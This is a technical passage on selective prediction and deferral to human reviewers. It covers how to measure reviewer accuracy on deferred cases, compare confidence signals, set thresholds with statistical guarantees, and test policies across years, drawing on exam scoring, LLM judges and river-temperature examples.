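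People seem to have expected a more even split between smooth and non-smooth galaxies than they got. In the batch that was 90% smooth, they also classified 86% of the non-smooth galaxies correctly, which means they called only about 57% of the batch smooth. Pesenti and colleagues compare this to pupils who doubt a correct answer because they have just ticked the same letter several times, but describe their evidence for that explanation as exploratory.

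Deferral alone can produce a queue made up mostly of one kind of case. When Pesenti and colleagues made one kind of galaxy scarce in the training data, its share of the deferred photographs rose from about half to about 90% under two of the three deferral methods they tried. A weaker exam cohort could similarly skew the queue towards zero-score answers if the engine's confidence is lowest on those answers. Markers might then do worse on the queue even though their skill and the difficulty of each answer had not changed.

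Much less is known about how workload affects accuracy. In the galaxy study, accuracy stayed flat over the 150 photographs, so tiredness did not set in within one short session, but a day of marking is much longer. None of these experiments varied the length of the queue or the time allowed for each case. Workload matters when the data change from year to year, because harder material can raise the deferral rate under a fixed threshold. If deferrals double and the number of markers stays the same, they have half as much time for each answer.

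The deferral rate also understates the work, since hard cases take longer. Bondi and colleagues allow 5 to 10 seconds for a deferred photograph and 1 second for an easy one. At those speeds, the roughly 1,000 photographs deferred each month take up to 3 hours, while the other 108,000 would take about 30 hours. The deferred 1% of photographs could therefore take about 9% of the time needed to review them all.

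### What the evidence on human-AI teams adds

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

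Most of these results are weaker evidence against deferral than they appear, because they concern a different arrangement. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and could lose accuracy by following bad advice or overruling good advice. Under deferral, nobody can overrule the model on accepted cases, and if reviewers don't see its output on deferred cases, they have no advice to follow. Only three of the experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance, and they divided it by sub-task. Their average gain was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a sizeable loss or a large gain.

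Vaccaro and colleagues' more useful result for deferral is that combining people with AI gained 0.46 where people alone were better than the AI alone and lost 0.54 where the AI was better. They describe experiments that used the same interface for each task and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI by itself. Perhaps people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust advice. If so, showing reviewers the model's output would help most where they are clearly more accurate than the model on the deferred cases.

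A 2025 re-analysis of the same 74 papers, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues), found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. Human–AI combinations did better in those conditions by 0.34 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. None of the experiments varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. Operators who pay experts to check deferred cases could still try sharing the experts' answers with reviewers, since this would add little expense.

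### Hiding or showing the model's output

The case for hiding the output is strongest when the model does badly on deferred cases. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, seeing the prediction without being told of the deferral raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. If $a$ is the model's accuracy on deferred cases, showing the prediction therefore helps when

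$$5.1\,a > 8.7\,(1-a), \qquad \text{or } a > 63\%.$$

The model was right on 50% of the test photographs, so showing reviewers its predictions lowered their accuracy by about 1.8 points. In the full deferred set, where the model was right on 57.7%, the same effects would lower accuracy by only 0.7 points. The exam engine in the earlier example was right on 65% of deferred answers in its good year, just above the 63% break-even point, so showing its predictions would help slightly. The 63% figure comes from one group of reviewers and one kind of photograph, but operators with enough adjudicated cases can calculate their own.

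People also relied on the prediction more when they were unsure. Bondi and colleagues found that seeing the prediction raised agreement with the model by 11.6 points when people had low confidence in their own answer and by 4.5 points when they had high confidence. Reviewers are most likely to be unsure about deferred cases. They may also be used to the model being right nearly all the time and not realise how much worse it is on the cases it defers.

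Hiding the model's output from reviewers throws information away. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes an extreme example in which the model sees one feature of a case and the human sees another. Either of them deciding alone is right half the time, while a predictor that combines both features does better. Hiding the output may also slow reviewers down. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a test on court cases, an AI assistant improved reviewers' accuracy by 6.0% and cut the time they spent on each requirement by over 25%. However, the reviewers used the assistant on cases in general, and the benefit may be smaller on the cases where a model is least reliable.

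*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compared policies for dividing fact-checking cases between a model and people. The best policy automated the cases where the model was confident, gave people the uncertain ones and showed them the model's prediction, but showing the prediction had a negligible effect on accuracy. People gave the prediction too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement.

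Hiding the model's answer from reviewers also makes measurement easier, because once they have seen it, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that it is right. An operator who wants both independent decisions and the model's help can have reviewers record a decision first, then see the answer and revise if they wish. This takes some extra time, but comparing the two decisions shows whether the answer helped.

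### A procedure

The basic test is to mix a random sample of deferred cases with a random sample of accepted ones and give the batch to the usual reviewers, without the model's output or any sign of which cases it deferred. Including accepted cases keeps reviewers from guessing that every case is hard. It also shows how accurate humans are on those cases, which is needed to compare the combined system with humans working alone. Sampling the two groups separately is more efficient than sampling from the whole pool, since at a 20% deferral rate a random sample of 200 would contain only about 40 deferred cases. The operator can then estimate human accuracy on all cases by weighting the accuracy in each group by that group's share of the whole pool.

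Someone other than the reviewer has to decide the right answers, because human accuracy is 100% by definition if the reviewer's own decision counts as correct. A second reviewer can read each case independently, with an expert to settle disagreements, or a panel can judge every case, as in the clinician study. Whoever settles a case should not see the model's confidence or know which answer came from the model.

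Suppose the sample contains $n$ deferred cases. Let $b$ be the number that only the reviewer got right and $c$ the number that only the model got right. The estimated human advantage and its standard error are

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose markers get 170 of 200 deferred answers right and the engine gets 130. If only the marker is right on 56 answers and only the engine on 16, the markers' advantage is 20 points with a standard error of 4, giving a 95% interval of about 12 to 28 points. At a 20% deferral rate, deferral then adds between 2.4 and 5.6 points to overall accuracy. The markers' own accuracy is 85%, with an interval of roughly 79% to 89%. With the same proportions in a sample of 50, the standard error would double and the interval for the advantage would run from about 4 to 36 points. Small advantages take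 many more answers to confirm. If the marker and engine still differed in correctness on 36% of answers, estimating the advantage to within 2 points would take about 3,500 answers.

Cases on which the reviewer and the model give the same answer don't affect $\hat{\Delta}$, because both are right or both are wrong. An operator with little expert time can therefore have experts check only the disagreements and still learn whether deferral helps. But checking only those cases doesn't measure how accurate the reviewers are. In the Serengeti experiment, people agreed with about half of the model's errors, and counting those agreements as correct would have overstated the accuracy of both the people and the model.

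The formula treats every case as independent, so it understates the uncertainty when a few reviewers each judge many cases. The design of the clinician study implies about 480 unaided diagnoses on the hand-picked conditions. If these were independent, the interval would extend about 4 points on either side of 66%. Jabbour and colleagues allowed for repeated clinicians and patients, and their interval is more than twice as wide, from 56% to 75%. Spreading the sample over many reviewers and cases reduces the uncertainty, and resampling whole reviewers when computing the interval helps account for what remains.

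The blind batch measures how well people decide deferred cases under test conditions. In live work, they may know that the system deferred, face a more lopsided mix of cases or have less time. The operator should therefore also draw a random sample of live decisions on deferred cases and have the same experts adjudicate them, because whether deferral helps depends on live accuracy. If live accuracy is well below accuracy in the blind batch, the operator should examine the working conditions, starting with queue length and time per case, which it should record with each decision.

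These measurements need repeating every year, because reviewers leave, training changes and the queue grows or shrinks. Including some of last year's adjudicated cases, given to reviewers who haven't seen them, helps show whether the reviewers or the cases have changed. Suppose markers got 85% of last year's deferred answers right. If this year's markers get 84% of those same answers right but only 76% of the new ones, the new answers are probably harder. If they get 76% of both, the markers or their training have probably changed, and moving the threshold won't fix that.

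## Choosing the confidence signal and the threshold

The confidence signal limits how many errors any threshold can catch. The threshold determines how many cases go to people, and whether the workload or the error rate changes when the data shift.

### Four kinds of confidence signal

Most classifiers compute a probability for every possible output, and the confidence signal that takes the least extra computation is the probability of the output the classifier picks. An operator can instead train a separate model to predict errors, as Cambium does in Texas, or run several models (or one model several times) and measure how much the outputs agree. With a language model, the operator can also prompt it for a numerical confidence rating.

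*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) compared three of these signals on language-model judges. Each judge picks the better of two chatbot answers or two summaries, and its verdict counts as right if it matches the majority of human annotators. To measure agreement, the researchers prompted each judge five times, each time with example verdicts from a different annotator, and averaged the resulting probabilities, a method they call simulated annotators. The table gives each signal's calibration error (ECE) and how well it ranks right verdicts above wrong ones (AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance).

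| Judge and signal | ECE, chatbot answers | AUROC, chatbot answers | ECE, summaries | AUROC, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, own probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |
| Mistral 7B, own probability | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.306 | 0.613 |
| Mistral 7B, stated confidence | 0.414 | 0.490 | 0.335 | 0.578 |
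| Mistral 7B, simulated annotators | 0.075 | 0.632 | 0.103 | 0.654 |

Agreement was the best confidence signal throughout, but on summaries GPT-4's own probability ranked errors almost as well. There, agreement mostly improved calibration, which matters less to an operator who sets the threshold on labelled cases. On chatbot answers, agreement improved the ranking itself.

Jung and colleagues also tried replacing the verdicts in the example prompts with random ones. GPT-4's AUROC on chatbot answers was still 0.705, so most of the improvement there seems to come from averaging several prompts rather than from imitating real people. On summaries, random verdicts gave 0.734, hardly better than the model's own probability. In another test, using five simulated annotators instead of one raised the share of cases the system accepted from 60.9% to 63.2% at the same accuracy target, but cost more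 than four times as much.

The judges in that table, whose stated confidence looks close to useless, are several generations old. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested newer models on 2,100 decisions from the education non-profit Khan Academy. Each decision was whether a pupil's chatbot conversation about a high-school mathematics problem met one criterion of a rubric. Three experts judged every decision, and their majority verdict counted as correct. Small models gave a verdict and then the probability that it was right, on a scale from 0 to 100. Low-confidence decisions went to a larger model from the same company, not to a human, so the results don't measure how well people would decide them.

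The table uses kappa, which measures agreement with the experts beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect agreement.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 nano, then GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.857 | 0.757 | 0.678 |
| Different confidence values stated | 13 | 36 | 3 |
| Threshold | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Decisions escalated | 7% | 47% | 13% |
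| Kappa, small model alone | 0.783 | 0.677 | 0.740 |
| Kappa, with escalation | 0.802 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| Kappa, large model alone | 0.819 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Small model's kappa on escalated decisions | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.250 |
| Large model's kappa on escalated decisions | 0.471 | 0.669 | 0.513 |

With the Claude pair, escalating 7% of decisions closed about half the gap between the small model and the large one. The GPT pair closed nearly all of a wider gap, but escalated almost half its decisions. GPT-5.4 nano was underconfident, so a threshold of 0.80 escalated many correct verdicts.

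Gemini Flash-Lite output only three different confidence values, and 87% of its decisions had a confidence of 0.99 or more. A threshold cannot separate cases with the same value, so it could defer none of the cases, all of them, or one of only two fractions in between. Deferring exactly 10% would require choosing at random among tied cases.

Burleigh concludes that the quality of the confidence signal determines whether escalation works, but the comparison between pairs is weak evidence for this. The Gemini pair fell short of its large model by 0.026 (95% interval 0.010 to 0.042) and the Claude pair by 0.017 (−0.005 to 0.039), so the true shortfalls could easily be equal.

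The small models were less confident on the 10% of decisions that divided the experts, and the experts took longer on decisions where the models had low confidence. Deferring low-confidence cases would therefore send people decisions that take longer and that they are more likely to disagree on. Claude Haiku's AUROC fell from 0.876 on unanimous decisions to 0.620 on divided ones, partly because a two-to-one majority is a weak standard of correctness.

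There is less evidence on models trained to predict errors. Burleigh cites a benchmark by Chuang and colleagues in which trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal state as input, did better than stated confidence. But the benchmark's language models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters. An error predictor also needs labelled cases of its own and can overfit them, as one learned rule did in work by Jitkrittum and colleagues.

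For a conventional exam engine, the plain probability may be good enough. Funayama, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Cost and Quality*, scored short answers to 10 English and 17 Japanese questions and compared three signals: the model's own probability, the variance from a Gaussian process (a regression model that estimates its own uncertainty), and a trust score. The trust score compares an answer's distance $d_p$ from the nearest training answer with the predicted score to its distance $d_c$ from the nearest one with any other score:

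$$\text{trust} = \frac{d_c}{d_p + d_c}$$

An answer far from all the training answers gets a trust score near 0.5, however high the model's probability, so it may catch some novel cases that the probability misses. On these datasets, though, the three signals did about equally well at keeping scoring errors near a chosen target.

An operator can compare signals on last year's labelled cases by taking the cases each signal would defer at the planned rate and counting how many more of them humans get right than the model does. This count is more useful than AUROC, which averages over every possible threshold. However, any signal can stop ranking cases by how likely the model is to be wrong when the data shift.

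### Three threshold rules

The simplest rule defers every case below a fixed confidence value, such as 0.80. Another bases the cut-off on last year's workload, using a percentile of last year's scores, and keeps it fixed through the new year. A within-batch rule ranks the cases in each new batch by confidence and defers a fixed share, such as the least confident tenth.

Suppose an engine scores 1,000 answers a year. This year's questions are harder, but the engine's accuracy within each confidence band is the same as before.

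| Confidence | Engine's accuracy | Answers last year | Answers this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 98% | 700 | 500 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 85% | 200 | 300 |
| Below 0.80 | 60% | 100 | 200 |

Last year a threshold of 0.80, which was also the 10th percentile, deferred 10% of answers and left an error rate of 4.9% on the accepted ones. If the operator keeps that value, the deferral rate doubles to 20% and the error rate rises to 6.9%, because more of the accepted answers are now only just above the threshold. A within-batch rule keeps the deferral rate at 10%, but it accepts 100 answers from the lowest band. If the engine gets 60% of answers right throughout that band, the error rate on accepted answers rises to 10.6%.

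The within-batch rule does better when the confidence scores drift but still rank the answers in the same order. In the earlier exam example, always deferring the least confident fifth of answers would have raised overall accuracy from 86% to 88% in the year the engine was overconfident. In an easy year, the same rule can send markers answers that the engine would mark more accurately than they do. None of the three rules responds to concept shift, because it leaves the confidence scores unchanged.

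Measurement Incorporated, an American scoring company, uses a within-batch rule because pupils' answers arrive over several weeks and it can't wait for them all before sending some to markers. In 2025 its researchers compared this rule with an absolute threshold, a single cut-off based on all the answers to a question. They used ten questions with more than 70,000 answers each, and both methods flagged about a tenth of the answers.

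The two methods flagged largely the same answers. The overlap, measured by the F1 score, ranged from 91% to 98%, and kappa ranged from 0.90 to 0.98. On the question with the least overlap, each method flagged about 600 answers that the other did not. The answers flagged by the within-batch rule had slightly higher confidence, as expected when some batches contain few hard answers. The researchers also report a test that found no systematic disagreement, but this result was almost inevitable because the test checks whether one method flags more answers than the other, and both flagged nearly the same number.

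These figures support the company's use of batches within one testing season. They don't measure accuracy, because the researchers did not compare the flagged answers with correct scores. They also don't test a cut-off carried over from an earlier year, because the absolute threshold came from the same answers as the batches. In the invented example above, last year's cut-off would flag 200 answers and the within-batch rule would flag 100 of those, so the F1 score would be only 67%.

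### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

An operator may care more about the error rate on accepted cases than about the workload. Jung and colleagues choose a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee on that rate, using an approach known as Learn then Test, which treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. The steps are:

1. Choose a target error rate $\alpha$ for accepted cases and a probability $\delta$ of missing it that would be tolerable.
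2. Collect labelled calibration cases that played no part in training the model.
3. Start with a strict threshold, and count the calibration cases it accepts ($n$) and the errors among them ($k$).
4. Find the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with so few errors, $$R^{+} = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\},$$ where $\text{Bin}(n, R)$ is the number of errors in $n$ independent cases that each have probability $R$ of being wrong.
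5. If $R^{+}$ is at most $\alpha$, lower the threshold and repeat. At the first failure, stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 labelled answers and wants at most 5% errors among accepted ones, with a 10% risk of missing that target.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound $R^{+}$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 3.2% | pass |
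| 0.90 | 600 | 18 | 3.0% | 4.1% | pass |
| 0.85 | 700 | 26 | 3.7% | 4.8% | pass |
| 0.80 | 800 | 36 | 4.5% | 5.6% | fail |

The operator should set the threshold at 0.85. At 0.80 the observed error rate is below the target, but a true rate of 5.6% would still produce 36 or fewer errors in 800 cases one time in ten. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 increases the deferral rate from 20% to 30%.

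Testing many thresholds would normally raise the chance that a bad one passes by luck, but the fixed order prevents this. The procedure can choose a threshold whose true error rate is above 5% only if it passes the strictest such threshold on its list, and the bound keeps the probability of that to at most $\delta$.

Conformal risk control offers a weaker guarantee with simpler arithmetic. It can limit the share of all cases that the system accepts and gets wrong, which is the model's contribution to overall error. With $N$ calibration cases, of which $k$ are accepted and wrong, the operator lowers the threshold as long as

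$$\frac{k+1}{N+1} \le \alpha.$$

At a threshold of 0.80 this comes to 37/1,001, or 3.7%, which would meet a 4% target. The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that misses the target. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) applies the method to several language-model judges at once, and reports the highest acceptance rate for a version that accounts for differences between the judges.

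None of these guarantees covers the deferred cases. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025), which combines abstaining with controlling error, explicitly leaves rejected cases to human review or another model. Meeting the target can lower overall accuracy. In the example, moving the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 sends markers 100 more answers, of which the engine has 90 right. Markers who are right on 85% of them would score 85 correctly, five fewer than the engine.

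### Why a new year can break the guarantee

The binomial step of the proof assumes that each accepted calibration case is an independent draw with the same chance of error as a future accepted case. Conformal risk control requires a slightly weaker assumption, exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration and future cases together does not change the probability of any result.

The guarantee still holds for new questions if the relationship between confidence and correctness is exactly the same as before. But last year's data can't show whether that relationship has changed, however much of it there is. With 100,000 calibration answers instead of 1,000 and the same proportions, the upper bound at 0.85 would fall from 4.8% to 3.8%. If a new rubric then raised the true rate to 8%, the larger sample would only have made the operator more confident in a bound that was too low.

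A change in the mix of cases can be enough to push a group's error rate above the intended limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a single threshold meant to keep the average error rate below 10%. When the proportions of the question groups changed moderately, at least one group exceeded 10% in 47% of resampled trials.

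Answers to the same exam question also tend to change together, so 1,000 answers to four questions provide much less evidence about next year's questions than 1,000 independent answers would. An operator with a long record could treat whole years as the exchangeable units. If nine past years and the next one are exchangeable, the chance that next year has the highest error rate of the ten is one in ten, ignoring ties. This guarantee is weak, and it fails if error rates are trending upward.

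*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares calibration on old labels, adaptation using unlabeled new cases, and an audit that labels some new cases. If both the inputs and their relation to the correct outputs shift, the old calibration may still work, but the operator has to measure whether it does or make a further assumption that justifies relying on it.

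Labelling a random sample of the new year's cases and running the procedure on them restores the guarantee for that year. With a 5% target and a 10% risk of missing it, a threshold can pass with as few as 45 accepted cases if none are errors. A threshold with an observed error rate close to the target needs many more, which is why Rabanser and Papernot recommend a large held-out set. The sample also has to cover the whole testing season, since pupils who sit the exam in the first week may differ from those who sit it later.

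### How the guarantee worked for language-model judges

Jung and colleagues tested their procedure on summaries, using 500 calibration cases. They set a target of 90% agreement with humans and allowed a 10% risk of missing it. They then split the data at random 1,000 times and counted how often the accepted verdicts met the target. Setting GPT-4's threshold at 0.90, as though its confidence were calibrated, met the target in 42% of the splits. Choosing the lowest threshold with an observed error rate under 10%, with no safety margin, met it in 47.5%. Their procedure met it in 90.8%, close to the 90% implied by the 10% risk.

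On chatbot conversations with a target of 85%, a threshold based on GPT-4's unadjusted confidence met the target in only 0.1% of splits. A threshold set to just meet the target on calibration data, with no safety margin, met it in 54.4% of splits, so this method has roughly an even chance of missing the target on new cases, even when the data don't shift. Funayama and colleagues set their thresholds this way. They also assumed that human graders make no errors, which would understate the overall error wherever graders do make them.

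The escalation in the title goes from cheaper judges to more expensive ones. Mistral 7B judges every case first, GPT-3.5 judges those on which Mistral has low confidence, and GPT-4 judges those on which GPT-3.5 also has low confidence. Each judge gets a third of the allowed risk $\delta$ and its own threshold, calibrated on the cases that earlier judges escalated. At the 85% target, the three judges together accepted 63.2% of conversations, and GPT-4 handled only 17.5% of those.

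People also disagree more on the cases where the method abstains. When Jung and colleagues collected three to five human verdicts per case, an average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on abstained cases, compared with 90.2% on accepted ones. A single reviewer given the abstained cases would therefore often disagree with the majority verdict, which defines the right answer.

The researchers also tested the guarantee under distribution shift by calibrating on answers from one set of chatbots and testing on answers from another. The guarantee held in more than 90% of splits at every target. This is encouraging for operators who use a judge on new chatbots, but it is little evidence that the guarantee would hold in a new year. The researchers divided the chatbots at random, so neither set was systematically harder to judge, and the conversations came from the same collection. In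 an exam programme, the new year's questions may all be harder, or the rubric may have changed for every answer.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) extends this approach by evaluating uncertain cases a second way before abstaining. The method accepted more cases than abstaining immediately did, and its observed error rate stayed at or below the target in every configuration tested. It requires access to the judge's internal scores, which some commercial providers withhold.

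### Thresholds that adapt as labels arrive

Adaptive conformal methods move the threshold whenever an output proves right or wrong, so they don't have to assume that future data will resemble past data. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) introduced the approach for prediction sets, which are lists of possible outputs meant to contain the correct one at a chosen rate.

The original method doesn't control the error rate on accepted cases. Suppose a system has two possible outputs and its prediction sets miss the correct one in 10% of all cases. A set containing both outputs cannot be wrong, so the errors all fall on sets with a single output. If the system accepts only those, and they make up half the cases, the error rate on accepted cases is 20%. Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025), in *Online selective conformal inference*, found in simulations that error rates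 were inflated in this way, and corrected the problem by updating the threshold only after accepted cases.

Write $t_j$ for the threshold at the $j$th accepted case, and let $e_j$ be 1 if the model's output was wrong and 0 if it was right. With a step size $\gamma$, the update is

$$t_{j+1} = t_j + \gamma\,(e_j - \alpha).$$

With a target error rate of 5% and a step size of 0.02, each error raises the threshold by 0.019 and each correct output lowers it by 0.001. One error therefore offsets 19 correct outputs, so the threshold stays level on average only when one accepted case in 20 is wrong. If more are wrong, the threshold rises and the system sends more cases to humans.

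For confidence between 0 and 1, Humbert and colleagues prove that after $N$ accepted cases

$$\text{error rate on accepted cases} \le \alpha + \frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma N}.$$

This holds for any sequence of cases, including one that runs from one year into the next. But the limit is loose at first. With the same step size, it is 10.1% after 1,000 accepted cases and 5.5% after 10,000. A step size of 0.1 would lower it to 6.1% after 1,000, but each error would then move the threshold by almost 0.1, making the workload fluctuate more.

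Humbert and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold in steps that shrink over time, so that it settles if the data are stable. Shrinking the steps makes the worst-case guarantee very weak. With the steps they used in one simulation, the guaranteed limit on the error rate after 10,000 accepted cases is still 30 points above the target, though the actual error rate came close to the target. Small steps also make the threshold slow to adapt to a late shift in the data, so the researchers suggest restarting the method when the data change.

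The guarantee covers the average over the whole run, so a system could make far too many errors in the first weeks of a testing season and offset them with excessive caution later, which would not help the pupils who got wrong scores early on. The original method's short-run guarantee required knowing the size of the shift in advance. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives guarantees for prediction sets over shorter periods without this requirement.

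A run of errors can also push the threshold so high that the system accepts nothing. It then gets no more feedback from accepted cases, so the threshold never comes back down. Humbert and colleagues show that any method with this kind of worst-case guarantee risks getting stuck unless its decisions are trivial. They suggest restarting from the data collected so far.

The main drawback is that the update needs the correct output for every accepted case, and deferral is meant to spare people from checking those cases. An exam programme that followed the method literally would have to mark every answer by hand. It could instead check a random tenth of the accepted answers and update the threshold using only those. The limit of 5.5% would then apply to the checked answers and would require 10,000 of them, or about 100,000 accepted answers in all. Estimating the rate for the unchecked answers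 would add some sampling error.

The method also assumes that each label is available before the next decision. It works well for predicting river temperature if a sensor records the true value the next day, whether or not an expert has looked at the forecast. Loan defaults, however, may take years to appear, so the threshold would reflect borrowers from an earlier economy.

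## Testing the policy on a later year

An operator with several years of labelled cases can test a deferral policy before relying on it, by replaying those years in order:

1. Train the model on the earliest years only.
2. Take the next year or two, hold back about a third of the cases, and use the rest to fit the confidence signal and choose the threshold.
3. Freeze the model, the signal and the threshold.
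4. Run the frozen policy on the held-back cases to get a reference.
5. Run it on each later year separately.

The choice of reference result matters because most systems do somewhat worse on cases they were not fitted on, even cases from the same year. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how different neural networks cope with data that change over time, therefore splits each period's cases 70/30. It tests a model on the held-back 30% from the periods the model was trained on, and on all the cases from later periods. The difference between the two results shows the decay over time.

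The replay should copy what the operator will do. A programme that refits its engine every year, as Texas does, should refit it in the replay too, using only the labels it would have had at the time of each refit.

Testing the policy requires five figures for each year: the deferral rate, the model's accuracy on accepted cases and on deferred cases, human accuracy on deferred cases, and overall accuracy. The table gives these figures for a hypothetical engine that scores 1,000 exam answers a year. To get the last column, subtract the engine's accuracy on deferred answers from the markers' accuracy on them, then multiply by the deferral rate.

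| | Deferral rate | Engine right, accepted | Engine right, deferred | Markers right, deferred | Overall accuracy | Added by deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 96.25% | 65% | 85% | 94.0% | 4.0 points |
| Test year 1 | 18% | 95% | 65% | 85% | 93.2% | 3.6 points |
| Test year 2 | 10% | 89% | 60% | 84% | 88.5% | 2.4 points |
| Test year 3 | 20% | 85% | 80% | 82% | 84.4% | 0.4 points |
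| Test year 4 | 25% | 94% | 60% | 80% | 90.5% | 5.0 points |

Years 2 and 3 show the two failures from the earlier exam example. The engine was overconfident in year 2, and in year 3 its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The questions were harder in year 4, but the engine's confidence fell along with its accuracy, and deferring to humans raised accuracy by more than it had in the reference. Overall accuracy was lower in all three years than in year 1, but that figure alone doesn't show that they need different remedies.

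### Why a random split hides the problem

Suppose the operator instead pooled all the years and split the answers at random into training, threshold-setting and test sets. The engine would then train on some answers to the year 3 questions and be tested on others, and the operator would set the threshold on the same mix of years as the test. Neither can happen in live use, because next year's pupils haven't written their answers yet. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) point out in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* that mixing past and future cases inflates the scores.

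Daily measurements are especially prone to this. A random split would often put one day in the training data and the next day in the test data, and a river's temperature changes little overnight.

Information from the test period can also leak through an operator's choices. Herzog and colleagues first tuned one of their malware detectors on all 36 months of data, including the months they used for testing. They then retuned it on the six months before the test period and used that result. Likewise, if a test year influenced the choice of confidence signal or threshold rule, the operator needs a different year to test that choice.

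### Why to resample whole years

Answers from one year share their questions, rubric and cohort, so treating them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

In the table, deferral added an average of 2.85 points over the four test years. Suppose the engine and the marker differed in correctness on 36% of deferred answers, as in the earlier example. If all 4,000 answers were independent, the 95% interval for the average gain would run from about 2.1 to 3.6 points.

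To resample whole years, the operator draws four years at random from the four available, allowing repeats, and averages their gains. The interval is the middle 95% of the averages from many such draws. It runs from 1.2 to 4.4 points and is about twice as wide as the first.

Resampling years still gives too narrow an interval when there are only four, because no resample can include a year worse than the worst on record. A standard t-interval for the average of the four yearly gains runs from −0.3 to 6.0 points. An operator with these results therefore can't rule out that deferral doesn't raise accuracy in an average year, even though it helped in all four.

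### The Columbia River, tested from 2015

Yu and colleagues split their data by date to test EcoTrust, their river-temperature framework. The task was to tell from weather and river-flow measurements whether the Columbia River at The Dalles was above 18°C, a temperature that can harm migrating salmon. They used August to November days from 1996 to 2024 and withheld the date from the models. They trained an ensemble of three tree-based models on 1,086 days before 2011, used 488 days from 2011 to 2014 for calibration, and tested the ensemble on 1,208 days from 2015 onwards. It was right on 92.7% of the test days.

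Warm days made up 69.8% of the training period, 54.3% of the calibration period and 55.4% of the test period. The proportion changed mostly between training and calibration, so this is a fairly mild test of anything fitted on the calibration years.

Yu and colleagues measured cost instead of accuracy. They assigned a cost of 1 to each review, 3 to a false alarm and 100 to a missed warm day. They chose these values for illustration and simulated the reviewers. If the reviewer is always right, the lowest-cost policy is to review a day predicted to be safe when the chance that the prediction is wrong is above 1%, and a day predicted to be warm when that chance is above 33%.

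The researchers compared Chow's rule, using the ensemble's own confidence, with a learned error model that combined six kinds of signal, including disagreement within the ensemble and distance from the training data. The 488 calibration days contained too few errors to train the error model, so they also used the early years, repeatedly refitting the ensemble on earlier dates and recording its errors on the next block of years. This added 707 days, for a total of 1,195. The ensemble got 8.2% of these wrong, or about 98.

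| With a perfect simulated reviewer | Chow's rule | Learned error model |
|---|---|---|
| Error ranking (AUROC) | 0.869 | 0.889 |
| Days reviewed | 31.0% | 44.0% |
| Cost per day | 0.416 | 0.567 |
| Cost per day from errors alone | 0.106 | 0.127 |

The last row subtracts the cost of the reviews from the total. The learned model ranked errors slightly better, but it sent more days to review and still left slightly costlier errors among the unreviewed days. AUROC covers the whole range of risk, whereas the decision on a predicted-safe day depends on whether its risk is above 1%. About 98 errors is very little data for estimating risks that small.

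Most of the difference in cost comes from the extra reviews. One missed warm day adds 0.083 to the daily cost, so the gap of 0.021 in the cost of errors amounts to less than one miss in ten years. A fully automatic policy that considered costs when deciding whether to predict a warm day had a cost of 0.596, barely more than the learned model's.

The framework's break-even of 93.05% belongs to the 44% of days that the learned error model deferred, not to the 31% that Chow's rule deferred. Yu and colleagues checked it by simulating reviewers who made random mistakes. Overall accuracy was 91.3% with reviewers who were right 90% of the time and 93.6% with reviewers who were right 95% of the time, compared with 92.7% without review. The identity gives almost the same figures:

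$$0.927 + 0.44 \times (0.90 - 0.9305) = 0.914, \qquad 0.927 + 0.44 \times (0.95 - 0.9305) = 0.936$$

The agreement confirms the arithmetic but says nothing about real reviewers, who make more mistakes on hard days than on easy ones.

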